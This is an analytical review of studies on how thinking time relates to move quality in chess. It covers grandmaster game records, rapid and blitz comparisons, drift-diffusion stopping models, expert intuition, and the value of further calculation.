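A time control offers a better test, because players receive extra time while the position hardly changes. In the grandmaster games studied by Strittmatter and colleagues, this usually happened after move 40. In the ten moves before the extra time, better deviations were 1.8 percentage points less common than in the rest of the game, and worse ones were 2.3 points more common. The grandmasters deviated about as often as at other times, but with worse results. These figures include players who still had plenty of time, so the effect on those in time trouble was probably larger.

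Vidulich and Tsang found a similar pattern in a separate sample of seven world champions, from Mikhail Botvinnik to Kasparov, who met in 11 title matches. Each player had 150 minutes for the first 40 moves. The champions averaged more than six minutes a move between moves 11 and 20, but less than two minutes between moves 36 and 40. Their average loss per move rose steadily from move 21 to move 40. They slowed down over the next five moves, and their average loss was much lower.

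Fatigue cannot explain this improvement, just as it cannot explain the peak in errors at move 40 that Künn and colleagues found. But overnight analysis may explain some of the better moves after move 40 in the title matches. In those years, officials normally adjourned an unfinished game after about five hours, roughly when the players reached move 40, and the players and their assistants could then analyse the position overnight. The tournaments of 2014 to 2017 had no adjournments, so their results are better evidence of how the clock affects play.

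The champions' fast moves show the effect of the clock most clearly. Vidulich and Tsang counted a move as fast if the published record showed no time spent on it, meaning it took less than a minute. Outside moves 36 to 40, fast moves lost less on average than slow ones, presumably because the champions moved quickly when the choice was easy. Between moves 36 and 40, fast moves made up 34 per cent of the total, and their average loss rose sharply. From move 21 onwards, fast moves also lost much more when the player had five minutes or less until the time control than when more time remained.

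Players may have thought about a fast move for longer than its recorded time, because they can also think while the opponent's clock is running. Vidulich and Tsang acknowledge that they cannot distinguish a quick intuitive choice from a move prepared this way in their data. Strittmatter and colleagues found no clear sign that players gain from this extra thinking time, as the balance of better and worse deviations did not clearly change with each additional minute the opponent had spent on the previous move.

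Dziwniel and Lu's model of human play, which takes account of the clock, also helps estimate how much time trouble worsens moves, measured in pawns. The researchers used 329,000 positions from online games to compare it with a version that had no clock information. For players in critical time trouble, the version without the clock predicted moves that were too good, and their average loss was 0.149 pawns smaller than the humans' actual loss. The version with the clock was off by only 0.014 pawns. Since both versions were tested on the same positions, the difference of roughly an eighth to a sixth of a pawn per move is an estimate of how much severe time trouble worsens online players' moves.

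## Do faster moves depart from the engine more often?

Players often move quickly even when they have plenty of time. In the abstract of their 2020 study, Strittmatter and colleagues write that faster decisions are associated with more frequent deviations from the equal-strength engine's play and with better performance. They repeat the claim in their conclusion and suggest that experience or intuition lets experts judge a position quickly and accurately. Zegners and colleagues make the same claim in the abstract of the first version, and it appears again in a 2022 talk abstract, *Complex Decisions and Performance Under Cognitively Bounded Rationality*.

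The estimates in both versions of the study show that players deviate more often when they think longer. The two halves of the claim are still compatible, because a player who finds the best move where the equal-strength engine misses it has deviated from the engine and outplayed it. If quick moves were often like this, they would be good evidence that intuition can beat calculation.

### What the 2020 estimates show

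The table shows how many percentage points the rate of benchmark deviations changes with each extra minute a player spent on a move. The average decision time was about two and a half minutes.

| Effect of one more minute of decision time | Any deviation | Better | Worse | Better minus worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision time alone | +2.23 | +0.91 | +1.32 | −0.41 |
| With remaining time, score, move number and complexity held constant | +2.17 | +0.71 | +1.46 | −0.75 |

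A move played a minute faster is therefore about 2.2 percentage points less likely to deviate from the equal-strength engine's choice. Better and worse deviations both become rarer, but worse ones decline more, so the second half of the claim, that faster moves are better on balance, still holds.

Both versions of the study also describe the estimates correctly in places. Zegners and colleagues plot the rate of deviation against decision time and write that players deviate more often when they deliberate longer. Strittmatter and colleagues say the same when they present their estimates, but state the opposite in their summary a few paragraphs later.

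The text of the first version suggests how the mistake arose. Zegners and colleagues write that the results support their prediction that faster decisions would deviate more often, but then report that slower decisions do. They also interpret the last column of the table as showing that faster decisions bring more of the deviations that improve on the engine's move. But that column gives only the difference between better and worse deviations. When a player decides a minute faster, better deviations fall by 0.91 points and worse ones fall by 1.32, so the difference rises by 0.41.

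The data support a weaker version of the claim, that quick deviations are slightly more likely than slow ones to improve on the engine's move, although more than half are still worse. Across all moves, 44 per cent of deviations are improvements. Based on the second row of the table, players who move instantly deviate for the better in an estimated 15.7 per cent of positions and for the worse in 18.7 per cent, so 46 per cent of their deviations are improvements. For moves that take ten minutes, the rates are 22.8 and 33.3 per cent, and the share falls to 41 per cent. These figures are rough because they assume a straight-line relationship, and the plot by Zegners and colleagues suggests a curve.

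The link between long thinks and deviations also depended on the clock, and was strongest when players had the least time left. With each extra hour remaining, the increase in deviations that went with a minute of thought was about 1.8 points smaller.

### Quick moves and the strong engine's first choice

In their 2022 working paper, Sunde and colleagues left out the equal-strength engine and checked only whether the player's move matched the strong engine's first choice. They analysed 80,359 moves from 1,592 classical games and excluded games with impossible clock readings, such as negative decision times. The players matched Stockfish 14's first choice in 56.5 per cent of positions.

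Players were 2.27 percentage points less likely to play the engine's best move for each extra minute they spent deciding. This estimate again compares moves by the same player in the same game, and it adjusts for the move number and whether the player was ahead or behind. Adjusting for remaining time, complexity and the evaluation gap as well reduced it to 1.64 points. At that rate, players who took one standard deviation longer to decide (4.2 minutes) were about 7 points less likely to match the engine.

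Faster moves therefore depart from the strong engine's choice less often, and they also lose less. The average loss grew by about 0.01 on the compressed pawn scale for each extra minute spent on a move, with or without the additional controls.

These controls are meant to measure how hard each position was. Complexity is the number of positions the engine had to examine to reach depth 24. The evaluation gap is the difference in score between the best and second-best moves, and it has a large effect. Other things equal, players were about 13 percentage points more likely to find the best move when it scored a full pawn above the second best than when the two were level. Adding the controls removed more than a quarter of the link between decision time and departures. They are crude measures of what a human finds difficult, so better ones might well remove more.

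Sunde and colleagues also found that the link between long thinks and poor moves was stronger in complex positions and in positions with a small evaluation gap. They take this as a sign that longer thought doesn't help players find the best move in such positions. But when they measured the loss in pawns instead of counting matches with the engine's move, the link was weaker in both kinds of position. It is therefore unclear from the data where extra thought is least useful.

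### Why more remaining time first looks harmful

When Sunde and colleagues accounted for decision time, complexity and the evaluation gap in their working paper, ten more minutes left on the clock went with a 0.6-point higher chance of playing the engine's first choice. When they left out those three factors, ten more minutes went with a 1.9-point lower chance, which seems to contradict the evidence that a shortage of time makes players worse.

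Most of this reversal comes from decision time. Players with ten more minutes left spent about one minute longer on the move, and each extra minute of thought went with a 1.64-point lower chance of matching the engine. This accounts for −1.6 points. The remaining −0.9 points must come from complexity and the evaluation gap, which means that players with more time left tended to face harder positions by these measures. In percentage points, the parts add up to the original estimate:

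+0.6 − 1.6 − 0.9 = −1.9.

The negative estimate mixes any benefit of having more time with the difficulty of the positions in which players have it and use it, so it doesn't show that they use extra time badly. The positive estimate has a problem too, because holding decision time constant produces the same odd comparisons as in the 2020 study.

Sunde and colleagues write that more remaining time goes with better decisions only when decision time is held constant. But they also found that in the run-up to move 40, when players are often short of time, they played the engine's first choice 1.0 point less often than at other times, even without adjusting for decision time. The difference grew to 4.3 points when the researchers adjusted for decision time and measures of difficulty, although the unadjusted difference was only marginally significant.

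In the 2020 study, players with more time did better relative to the equal-strength engine whether or not the researchers held decision time constant. One likely reason the result held both ways is that the engine also tends to play worse in hard positions, which cancels out part of the effect of difficulty. Checking only whether a move matches the strong engine's first choice does not correct for difficulty in this way.

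### Classical, rapid and blitz games

*Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, May 2026), by the same three researchers, extends the analysis to faster games. It uses more than 215,000 moves from in-person games between players rated at least 2,500, and again leaves out each player's first 15 moves. The first choices come from Stockfish 17, limited to depth 22. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the chance of playing Stockfish's first choice, controlling for remaining time, complexity and the evaluation gap.

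| | Classical | Rapid | Blitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical time per player | At least 2 hours | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move |
| Games | 1,497 | 1,007 | 1,181 |
| Moves | 80,633 | 62,825 | 73,945 |
| One more minute of decision time | −2.3 | −13.4 | −66.6 |
| The same, with controls | −1.8 | −10.8 | −55.0 |
| Ten more seconds, with controls | −0.3 | −1.8 | −9.2 |

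The classical games come from the same website and the same years as those in the earlier studies, so they are not an independent test. The rapid and blitz games are new evidence, and they show an effect in the same direction. A minute is a third of a player's starting time in blitz but a tiny part of it in a classical game, so the much larger figures for blitz do not mean that thinking works less well there.

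To compare the three formats fairly, the researchers sorted each format's decision times into ten equal-sized groups. The chance of playing the engine's first choice fell steadily from the fastest group to the slowest, by similar amounts in all three formats. Instant replies to obvious threats cannot explain the whole pattern, because the chance also fell among the slower groups.

The link was weaker when players had more time left. In a version of the analysis that let the link vary with circumstances, it was 2.1 points per minute in classical games for a player with an average amount of time left. It was about 0.3 points lower for every extra ten minutes on the clock.

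### How well the result holds up

Slower moves still matched the engine less often, and by about the same amount per minute, under several other measures of difficulty. These were the search depth at which the engine's final choice first ranked top, how much its score for the position changed as the search deepened, and the number of legal moves.

They also used the version of Maia that predicts the moves of players rated 1,900. Players chose the best move more often when Maia's predicted move was close to it in quality, as one would expect if Maia captures what people find easy to see. Accounting for this did not change the main result either. But players rated 1,900 and grandmasters may find different positions easy, so part of the difficulty probably remains unmeasured.

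Grandmasters might also think for a long time and then choose a good practical move that Stockfish ranks second. To test this, the researchers counted matches with Maia's prediction instead of Stockfish's first choice. Slower moves also matched Maia less often, and the drop per minute was larger than with Stockfish. This does not fully answer the objection, because a grandmaster who spends ten minutes finding a subtle alternative will often have a good reason to reject the move a club player would choose, and so will not match Maia.

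The researchers also replaced the strong engine with one limited to a shallower search, and quicker moves were again more likely to match the engine's first choice. This contradicts the 2020 abstract's claim that faster decisions deviate more often from a limited engine's play.

An unexpected move by the opponent may make a player both slower and less accurate, which could also produce the pattern. Players did think longer after moves that were surprising by the researchers' measures, but adjusting for this did not change the main finding. Excluding positions in which the opponent had just captured a piece or given check, which removes many forced recaptures, did not change it either. The link was negative in both middlegames and endgames, and whether players were ahead or behind. It did not vary systematically with rating, although everyone in the sample was very strong.

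### Choosing to move quickly and having to

These checks make it very likely that grandmasters' faster moves match the engine more often than their slower ones, but they do not show that playing faster improves the moves. A news report on the study, Rediff's *Why Less Thinking Time Can Improve Strategic Decisions* (2026), quotes the finding accurately but makes a causal claim in its headline. The researchers describe an association and point out that nobody assigned decision times at random. They favor the interpretation that players spend longer on moves they find harder.

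Slow moves can look worse even when thinking helps in every position. Suppose a player finds the best move in an easy position 80 per cent of the time after one minute and 85 per cent after five. In a hard position, the figures are 30 and 45 per cent. The player sensibly spends one minute on easy positions and five on hard ones. One-minute moves will then be best 80 per cent of the time and five-minute moves 45 per cent, a drop of almost nine points for each extra minute. Yet forcing the player to make every move in one minute would lower success in hard positions from 45 to 30 per cent.

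Comparing moves by the same player in the same game doesn't solve this problem, because one game can contain both easy and hard positions. Controlling for difficulty solves it only if the measures capture everything that makes a player stop and think. If they capture only part of it, the drop per minute will shrink but not disappear, as happened in both the 2022 and 2026 estimates.

In the world championship games that Vidulich and Tsang studied, quick moves lost less on average than slow ones, except just before move 40, when many players had to hurry. Moves that took less than a minute fell short of the engine's choice least often, but when they did, they tended to lose more than a pawn. As players took longer to decide, errors became more frequent but smaller.

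Vidulich and Tsang suggest that the extra time may have prevented bigger mistakes in difficult positions. If so, counting matches with the engine's first choice misses part of the benefit of thinking longer. Their explanation is plausible, but the quickest group also included moves made in time trouble, which may account for many of the large errors.

The 2022 working paper also has some evidence about the thinking time players get, without choosing it, while the opponent's clock runs. For each extra minute the opponent spent on the previous move, the player's chance of playing the engine's first choice rose by about 0.4 points, with the player's own decision time held constant. Players also tended to spend about eight seconds longer on their own move after each such minute, and allowing for this reduces the gain to about 0.2 points. In the same analysis, each extra minute that players chose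 to spend went with a drop of 1.7 points.

This is only suggestive, because opponents also choose when to think, and they may do so at turning points that change the position in other ways. The 2020 study, which used the equal-strength engine, found no clear gain. Still, the opponent's thinking time is less strongly tied than the player's own to the difficulty of the player's decision, and the negative link disappears when the opponent's time is measured.

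The most direct comparison is between earlier and later choices in the same position. Vidulich and Tsang describe a 2012 experiment in which Moxley and colleagues gave players five minutes for each tactical position and asked them to think aloud. In both the stronger group (average rating 2,194) and the weaker group (1,836), the moves players finally chose were better than the first moves they mentioned, especially in difficult positions. The stronger players kept their first idea 73 per cent of the time in easy positions but only 22 per cent in difficult ones.

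The first move a player mentions may not be the one they would play if they had to decide at once, so the experiment may overstate how much the extra minutes helped. The players were also well below grandmaster level. But because each comparison involves the same player and the same position, differences in difficulty between positions cannot explain the improvement.

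## Why can a quick choice be a good one?

Grandmasters match a strong engine's first choice more often when they move quickly. Yet in the 2012 experiment by Moxley and colleagues, experts and tournament players improved on their first ideas when they had five minutes to think. Two compatible explanations together account for these findings. Experienced players may recognise a good move almost at once because they have met similar positions before. They may also stop early when a choice is easy and keep thinking when it is hard, which would make slow moves look worse than quick ones even if thinking always helped.

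### Recognising a good move

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) traces research on expert intuition back to de Groot's finding that the best players notice promising moves early. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon attributed this to perceptual skill. They estimated that a chess master can immediately recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, and that strong players need about ten years of serious play to learn them. Simon later wrote that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A familiar pattern brings a good move to mind before the player calculates anything.

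Sunde and colleagues point out that players rarely face exactly the same position twice once the opening is over. But features such as a weakened king or a blocked chain of pawns do recur, and a master can recognise them in a position nobody has seen before.

Klein came to a similar view by studying commanders of firefighting crews. He and his colleagues expected commanders to compare two options, but most thought of only one. They imagined carrying it out, adopted it if it seemed to work, and altered it if it did not. They turned to the next most plausible option only when they could not easily fix the first. Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making. It includes some calculation, since the commander checks the idea before acting on it. De Groot had already described chess players checking moves in this way.

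This procedure is a form of satisficing, but the order in which players consider moves matters. In Salant and Spenkuch's model, players examine moves in random order and take the first that seems good enough. If five moves are good enough, including the best one, such a player finds the best move one time in five. If experience brings the best move to mind first three times in five, a player using the same stopping rule finds it three times as often, without extra search.

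In 2003, after studying athletes, Johnson and Raab turned this idea into a heuristic called take-the-first. People generate options from memory, starting with the one that best suits the situation, stop after three or four, and usually choose the first. Experts chose their first option more than 60 per cent of the time. The theory predicts that an expert's first option will be better than the later ones, and that experts will gain little from more time.

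Recognition can also mislead players. Psychologists have given them problems in which a familiar move works but a less familiar one works better. In one eye-tracking experiment of this kind, players who chose the familiar move kept looking at it, while the experts who found the better move gradually shifted their attention away from the familiar one. When the familiar move was a blunder, all the experts avoided it. So recognizing a familiar pattern may be more likely to make an expert miss a slightly better move than to make a serious mistake.

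### Testing the first idea

In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, Medvegy, Raab and colleagues (2022) tested take-the-first on 34 players, most of them from the European Universities Championship. Each player saw four positions, two calling for short-term tactics and two for long-term strategy. They had 15 seconds to write down a move, another 45 seconds to list other candidates, and four more minutes to decide whether to keep their first choice. Two grandmasters, helped by Stockfish 12, scored the moves from 1 (a losing blunder) to 5 (the best move).

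In *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent* (2026), Raab, Klenk and colleagues repeated the experiment online with the same positions and 92 weaker players, whose official ratings averaged below 2,000. The table gives the average scores.

| | After 15 seconds | After the extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Medvegy and colleagues, all positions | 3.05 | 3.36 |
| Raab and colleagues, all positions | 2.32 | 2.93 |
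| Raab and colleagues, tactical positions | 2.22 | 3.11 |
| Raab and colleagues, strategic positions | 2.41 | 2.75 |

More time led to better moves in both experiments, especially in tactical positions, where a single oversight can lose the game. In the 2022 experiment, the overall gain was statistically significant (p = 0.004).

The strongest group in that experiment, six grandmasters and four international masters with an average rating of 2,506, seemed to be an exception. Medvegy and colleagues found no difference in quality between the group's quick choices and its final ones, and they conclude that masters no longer benefit from extra time. But ten players and four positions give only 40 pairs of choices, too few to rule out a modest gain. The experiment also does not establish that masters gain less than other players, because the test of whether the benefit of time depended on playing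 strength was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Writing down a first move may also have made players reluctant to abandon it, which would hide some of the benefit of thinking longer.

The order in which players listed their candidate moves is better evidence for recognition. The masters' first candidate was clearly stronger than their second and third, while the other two groups' lists showed no such order. But a master can do some calculation in 15 seconds, so the first move listed may not come from recognition alone. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the masters listed slightly more moves than the weakest group, 3.6 on average against 2.8, although this difference could be due to chance.

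The weaker players in the replication showed no significant difference in quality between their first and later candidate moves. They kept their first move only 37 per cent of the time, so they rejected it in most cases, although Raab and colleagues interpret this as a sign that they relied on take-the-first. The players produced 2.2 options on average. If that number includes the first move, choosing at random would have kept it about 45 per cent of the time.

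Raab and colleagues also say in their abstract that intuitive choices were "not worse than deliberate ones", but the average score in their table rises by 0.61 points with more time. The significance tests in that table compare tactical with strategic positions, not quick choices with slow ones. With 92 players and four positions each, a rise of 0.61 is about six standard errors if we treat every choice as independent. Each player made several choices, so the choices are not fully independent and the true number of standard errors is smaller, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. The share of moves that the researchers classed as optimal also rose, from 7 to 13 per cent.

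These experiments support part of the recognition account. Masters' first ideas tend to be better than their next ones, and players of all strengths can find a reasonable move in 15 seconds. But the experiments do not show that a quick choice is better than a slow one in the same position. Explaining why quick moves look better in game records requires knowing which positions players answer quickly.

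### Why slow moves come from hard positions

Economists and psychologists use the drift-diffusion model to describe how people decide when to stop thinking. A person choosing between two options receives a stream of noisy evidence about which is better and keeps a running total. At time t the total is

Z(t) = δt + α√2 · B(t).

Here δ is the drift, the average rate at which evidence builds up for the better option. B(t) is Brownian motion, a random wandering, and α sets the strength of this noise. The person stops when the total reaches a boundary, +b for one option or −b for the other. In chess, the evidence would be what the player learns by looking at the consequences of two candidate moves.

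If an experimenter decides when the person must stop, later choices are more accurate, because the drift has had more time to outweigh the noise. If the person stops on reaching the boundary, the odds of being right are

e^(δb/α²) to 1,

as Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, show. Time appears in this formula only if the boundary changes. With a constant boundary and odds of 4 to 1, the person is right 80 per cent of the time after ten seconds and after ten minutes alike. The quick decisions are those in which the evidence happened to be strong early on, and this exactly offsets the advantage of having more time. If the boundary shrinks to half its height, the odds fall to 2 to 1 and accuracy falls to 67 per cent.

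That result applies to one problem repeated many times. In Fudenberg and colleagues' version, the decider faces many problems and does not know in advance how far apart the options are. A large difference produces a strong drift, so the total quickly reaches the boundary, usually on the correct side. The total takes much longer to get there when the difference is small and the drift is weak, so a long think is a sign that the choice was hard.

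The size of this effect is easy to work out in a simple case. Let both the noise and the spread of the options' values equal 1, and keep the boundary fixed at 2. The chance of being right after stopping at time t is then

Φ(2 / √(2(1 + t))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table compares it with the accuracy of the same person facing the same problems when somebody else sets the time.

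| Who sets the time | Right after 1 minute | Right after 7 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| An experimenter | 75% | 88% |
| The decider, by stopping at the boundary | 84% | 69% |

The person thinks the same way in both rows. Extra time helps by 13 points when someone else imposes it, but slow decisions look 15 points worse when the person chooses how long to think.

A decider who values their time would eventually lower the boundary. If no option is clearly ahead after long thought, the options are probably nearly equal, so more thought is worth little. Fudenberg and colleagues show that the best boundary eventually shrinks towards zero, roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the time spent deciding. They also prove that, averaged over many problems, slower decisions under the best stopping rule are never more accurate than faster ones. The proof assumes that the decider has correct beliefs about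 how widely the options tend to differ.

*Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices* covers a person who can divide attention between two options but starts out equally unsure of both. *Dynamically Aggregating Diverse Information* (2019) shows that earlier choices are still at least as accurate as later ones when the person is more uncertain about one option and begins by studying only that one. A chess player might do this when comparing a routine recapture with an unfamiliar sacrifice.

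Comparisons between people can show the opposite, as on short reasoning problems, where people who answer faster are less likely to be right. The model of Fudenberg and colleagues also predicts this if some people are less willing to spend time thinking, because they settle for weaker evidence. Studies of chess moves avoid this complication by comparing moves that the same player made in the same game.

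### When a problem is too hard to think about

A quick choice can make sense when a problem is very hard. Gonçalves (2024), in *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity*, studies a decision-maker who knows how informative the evidence will be and loses something with every minute of thinking. As problems get harder, accuracy always falls, but thinking time first rises and then falls, because each minute spent on a very hard problem yields too little information to justify continuing.

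In the simplest case, a decider chooses between two options that seem equally good at the start. If each minute of thought takes away a twentieth of the reward for choosing correctly, the decider spends the most time on problems of medium difficulty, averaging about 2.7 minutes and getting 87 per cent right. Much easier problems take about 50 seconds, and the decider gets 99 per cent right. Much harder ones take only half a minute, and the decider gets 55 per cent right, barely better than chance.

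Players may move quickly because they find the choice easy or because they have given up on finding the answer. Giving up cannot be common among grandmasters' quickest moves, because those moves match the engine most often. It may be more common among beginners, who have less to gain from a long calculation. Gonçalves finds that more able people should decide faster than others in simple problems but more slowly in very complex ones, where only they can make progress. A quick answer is therefore poor evidence of skill unless we know how hard the problem was.

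### What the game records can tell apart

Sunde and colleagues argue that grandmasters' moves fit the model in which the decider is unsure how much the options differ in value. Players moved faster when one move was clearly best, and their faster moves were better. These results do fit the model, but they are a weak test of it, because Fudenberg and colleagues prove that any boundary for when to stop thinking can be the best one if the cost of thinking changes over time in a suitable way. In chess, the value of a minute does change, since time becomes scarcer as the clock runs down. Unless researchers measure that cost separately, the theory could also fit the opposite result, with slower moves being better.

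The records are even less informative about recognition. A chess program with no stored patterns could search until one move had a clear lead over the others. It would stop early in easy positions and late in hard ones, so its quick moves would match a stronger engine's choices more often. This is the pattern found in grandmasters' games, and the program would produce it without intuition. Strittmatter and colleagues therefore had too little evidence to treat the quality of fast decisions as a sign of experience or intuition, although recognition may well be one reason why a position is easy for a particular player.

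An engine's measures of difficulty also miss what is hard for a particular player. Suppose two grandmasters reach the same position, but only one has played that pawn structure before, for twenty years. Stockfish's search time and evaluation gap are the same for both. The experienced player moves in a minute, while the other thinks for ten and may still get a worse result. In a regression that holds the engine's measures constant, any difference in their results will appear to be an effect of decision time.

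Experiments that set the player's thinking time avoid this difficulty, and those by Moxley, Medvegy, Raab and their colleagues partly avoid it. In all three, players' later choices were better on average than their earlier ones in the same positions, the opposite of the pattern in game records. We would expect this difference if players choose to think longest about hard positions. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015), an earlier version of the article by Fudenberg and colleagues, cites similar evidence from laboratory studies outside chess, in which slower decisions were less accurate under normal conditions but more accurate when the experimenters rewarded speed.

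The main gap in the evidence concerns grandmasters, who supplied the game records but made up only six of the 34 players in the 2022 experiment. Their play in blitz and just before move 40 suggests that they too need time, but stress and a different attitude to risk may also affect their moves in these situations.

### An experiment that would separate the two

A better experiment would show grandmasters many positions and randomly assign a time limit of ten seconds, one minute or five minutes to each. In other positions, the players would choose when to stop thinking. No player would see the same position twice, so nobody would be committed to an earlier answer. Researchers could interrupt players without warning to learn what they know at that moment, or announce the limit beforehand to learn how well they can adapt to it.

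Suppose that half the positions are clear and half are unclear, and that thinking for five minutes instead of one raises a player's chance of finding the best move from 80 to 84 per cent in clear positions and from 40 to 55 per cent in unclear ones. If thinking time were assigned at random, the player would find the best move 60 per cent of the time with one minute and about 70 per cent of the time with five. If the player instead chose to spend one minute on clear positions and five on unclear ones, the rates would be 80 per cent for one-minute moves and 55 per cent for five-minute moves, a gap of 25 points in favour of the quicker moves. The difference between the two comparisons would measure how much the player's choice of thinking time distorts the records.

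To measure recognition, the researchers would also need to vary how familiar the positions were. Half could contain structures the player often reaches in tournaments, and half could contain unusual ones. The two sets should be equally hard for other strong players who are equally unfamiliar with both. If recognition matters, players should do much better after ten seconds in the familiar half, and the extra minutes should help less there. Otherwise, the two halves should give similar results. Either way, slow moves could still look worse whenever players chose their own time.

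Gonçalves suggests a way to detect how difficult a choice feels to one person. The researcher offers a tiny extra payment for choosing one of two options and observes how often choices change. People who see clearly which option is better will ignore the payment, while those who are unsure will tend to choose the option that carries it. In a chess experiment, the two options could be candidate moves, and the size of the shift would indicate how hard the decision was for those players, regardless of the engine's evaluation. Estimating the shift for a single grandmaster would require many similar positions.

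### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Chess suits intuition unusually well. Kahneman and Klein, who started with opposing views of intuition, agree that it becomes reliable only when there are regular cues to what will happen and people have enough opportunity to learn them. Chess meets both conditions. The rules never change, the same patterns lead to similar results, and a serious player spends thousands of hours learning them.

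Experienced nurses can meet the conditions too. In one study, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit noticed infections in infants before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Long-term political forecasters do not meet the conditions, apparently because events so far ahead offer no reliable cues. The highly educated experts whom Philip Tetlock followed for years did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Experience can even teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who predicted which patients would develop typhoid and felt their tongues to check. His predictions came true because he did not wash his hands and infected the patients himself.

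An expert can also be reliable in one part of a job and unreliable in another. Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well but signs of fraud badly. Expertise does seem to matter within a suitable field. *When should I trust my gut?* (2012) reports two laboratory studies, one on basketball and one on spotting fake designer handbags. In both, intuition did better relative to analysis among people who knew the field well than among those who didn't.

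The link between speed and accuracy may also fail when evidence seems stronger than it is. In the drift-diffusion model, people stop early because the evidence seems strong, which works only if that impression is usually right. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because a wrong intuition feels no different from a right one. Their example is a bat and a ball that together cost $1.10, where the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Almost everyone immediately thinks that the ball costs 10 cents. The correct answer is 5 cents, but about half the students at leading American universities, and about 90 per cent at somewhat less selective ones, gave a wrong intuitive answer.

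## Do players spend their thinking time where it helps?

Grandmasters think longer about positions they find hard, but difficulty alone is a poor reason to do so. Spending ten minutes comparing five equally good moves gains nothing, while ten seconds of checking may save the game if the most natural move loses by force. To judge whether players use their time well, researchers need to estimate how much further thought would improve the move and how useful that time would be later in the game.

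### The value of computation

A theory called rational metareasoning weighs these two quantities against each other. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) traces it to work that Russell and Wefald published in 1991 on how a program should decide which calculations to carry out. The value of a computation c is the expected improvement in the choice, less the cost of the time or energy it uses:

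VOC(c) = E[max U after c] − max U now − cost(c),

where max U is the estimated value of whichever move looks best. A rational player carries out the calculation with the highest value and moves once no calculation has a positive value.

Suppose a player thinks a safe capture has an expected score of 0.55. The alternative is a sacrifice with an expected score of either 0.65 (probability 0.4) or 0.40 (probability 0.6), an average of 0.50, and two minutes of calculation would show which. Without calculating, the player captures and expects 0.55. After calculating, the player plays the sacrifice if it works and captures if it doesn't, which gives 0.4 × 0.65 + 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.59, a gain of 0.04. Using those two minutes might lower the expected score by 0.01 with an hour left, so the player should calculate, but by 0.10 with three minutes left, when the player should capture at once.

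Six times out of ten, this player will calculate for two minutes and then make the capture anyway. The time is still well spent, because the player couldn't have known the answer beforehand. But if the sacrifice could never be worth more than 0.54, calculating it would have no value, however hard it was to assess. The player must also consider longer calculations, since two minutes of thought may change the choice even when one minute cannot.

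A player who stops to think also gives the opponent time to prepare. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) models a game in which both players prepare while only one player's clock runs. Under certain conditions, an attack becomes available before its defence does. It can then be best to attack during that interval, even if the player has not yet established that the attack is the best move. However, estimates by Sunde and colleagues suggest that in grandmaster games the opponent gains little from the extra time.

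### Measuring the benefit of thought

*Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) estimated the benefits and drawbacks of thinking from about 12.5 million Lichess games played in 2019. The games had 11 time limits, from one minute per player to 30 minutes plus 20 seconds a move. The study used roughly moves 8 to 38 of each game, to avoid memorised openings and unusually long endgames.

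To measure the benefit, they compared two choices by Stockfish 14 in each position. The first came from a search to depth 1, which scores the position immediately after each move and represents a choice made without calculation. The second came from a search to depth 15, at which Stockfish plays above grandmaster level. They converted the deep search's scores into winning chances, ignoring the clock, and defined

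benefit = U₁₅(best move) − U₁₅(depth-1 choice).

The benefit is zero if the deeper search selects the same move as the depth-1 search. In one example with a large benefit, the depth-1 search selects a pawn capture with Black's queen. This takes the queen away from Black's king and allows a winning attack that starts with a rook sacrifice. The deeper search finds a queen move that prevents the attack by offering an exchange of queens.

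Under all 11 time limits, players thought longer when the benefit was larger. When the benefit rose from 0 to 0.4, or 40 percentage points of winning chances, average thinking time rose by about 0.67 seconds in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games. Both increases are about 1 per cent of the starting time. Thinking time rose most steeply at small benefits and then levelled off.

These are modest responses, given that a mistake worth 40 percentage points will often decide the game. The researchers also calculated the rank correlation between benefit and thinking time for each player in each game. The averages were mostly between about 0.1 and 0.2, and even 0.2 accounts for only 4 per cent of the variation in ranks. The correlations must be weak partly because a depth-1 search is a crude stand-in for a person's first impression. The main results still held when the researchers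 used other engines and other ways of choosing and scoring moves.

Stronger players' thinking times followed the benefit of thinking more closely under every time limit, though Russek and colleagues call the difference modest. The difference could have arisen because strong players' first impressions are more like Stockfish's. To check, the researchers replaced Stockfish's depth-1 choice with the prediction of a program trained on weaker players' moves, and found the same pattern.

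### What a player can know before thinking

The benefit measured this way depends on the result of the calculation, which players do not know when they decide whether to calculate. So Russek and colleagues also estimated an expected benefit. They took the five moves that looked best at depth 1, treated each move's true value as normally distributed around its depth-1 score, and averaged the benefit over all the possible values.

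With only two moves, the expected benefit is

s · φ(m/s) − m · Φ(−m/s),

where m is the gap between the two estimates, s is the standard deviation of the error in that gap, φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is its cumulative probability. Suppose the estimates are 0.55 and 0.50. If each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the expected benefit is 0.010. If the standard deviation is 0.15, it is 0.062. Tripling the uncertainty makes thought about six times as valuable, although the same move looks best in both cases.

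Expected benefit predicted thinking time better than actual benefit did. It predicted thinking time even in positions where the actual benefit was zero because the deep search confirmed the depth-1 choice. In those positions, an increase of 0.1 in expected benefit was associated with about four more seconds of thought. The researchers give the example of an endgame in which the depth-1 search rates a king move only slightly above the alternatives, though it is the only way to stop the opponent's plan. A player who spends time confirming that move doesn't find a better one, but has good reason to check.

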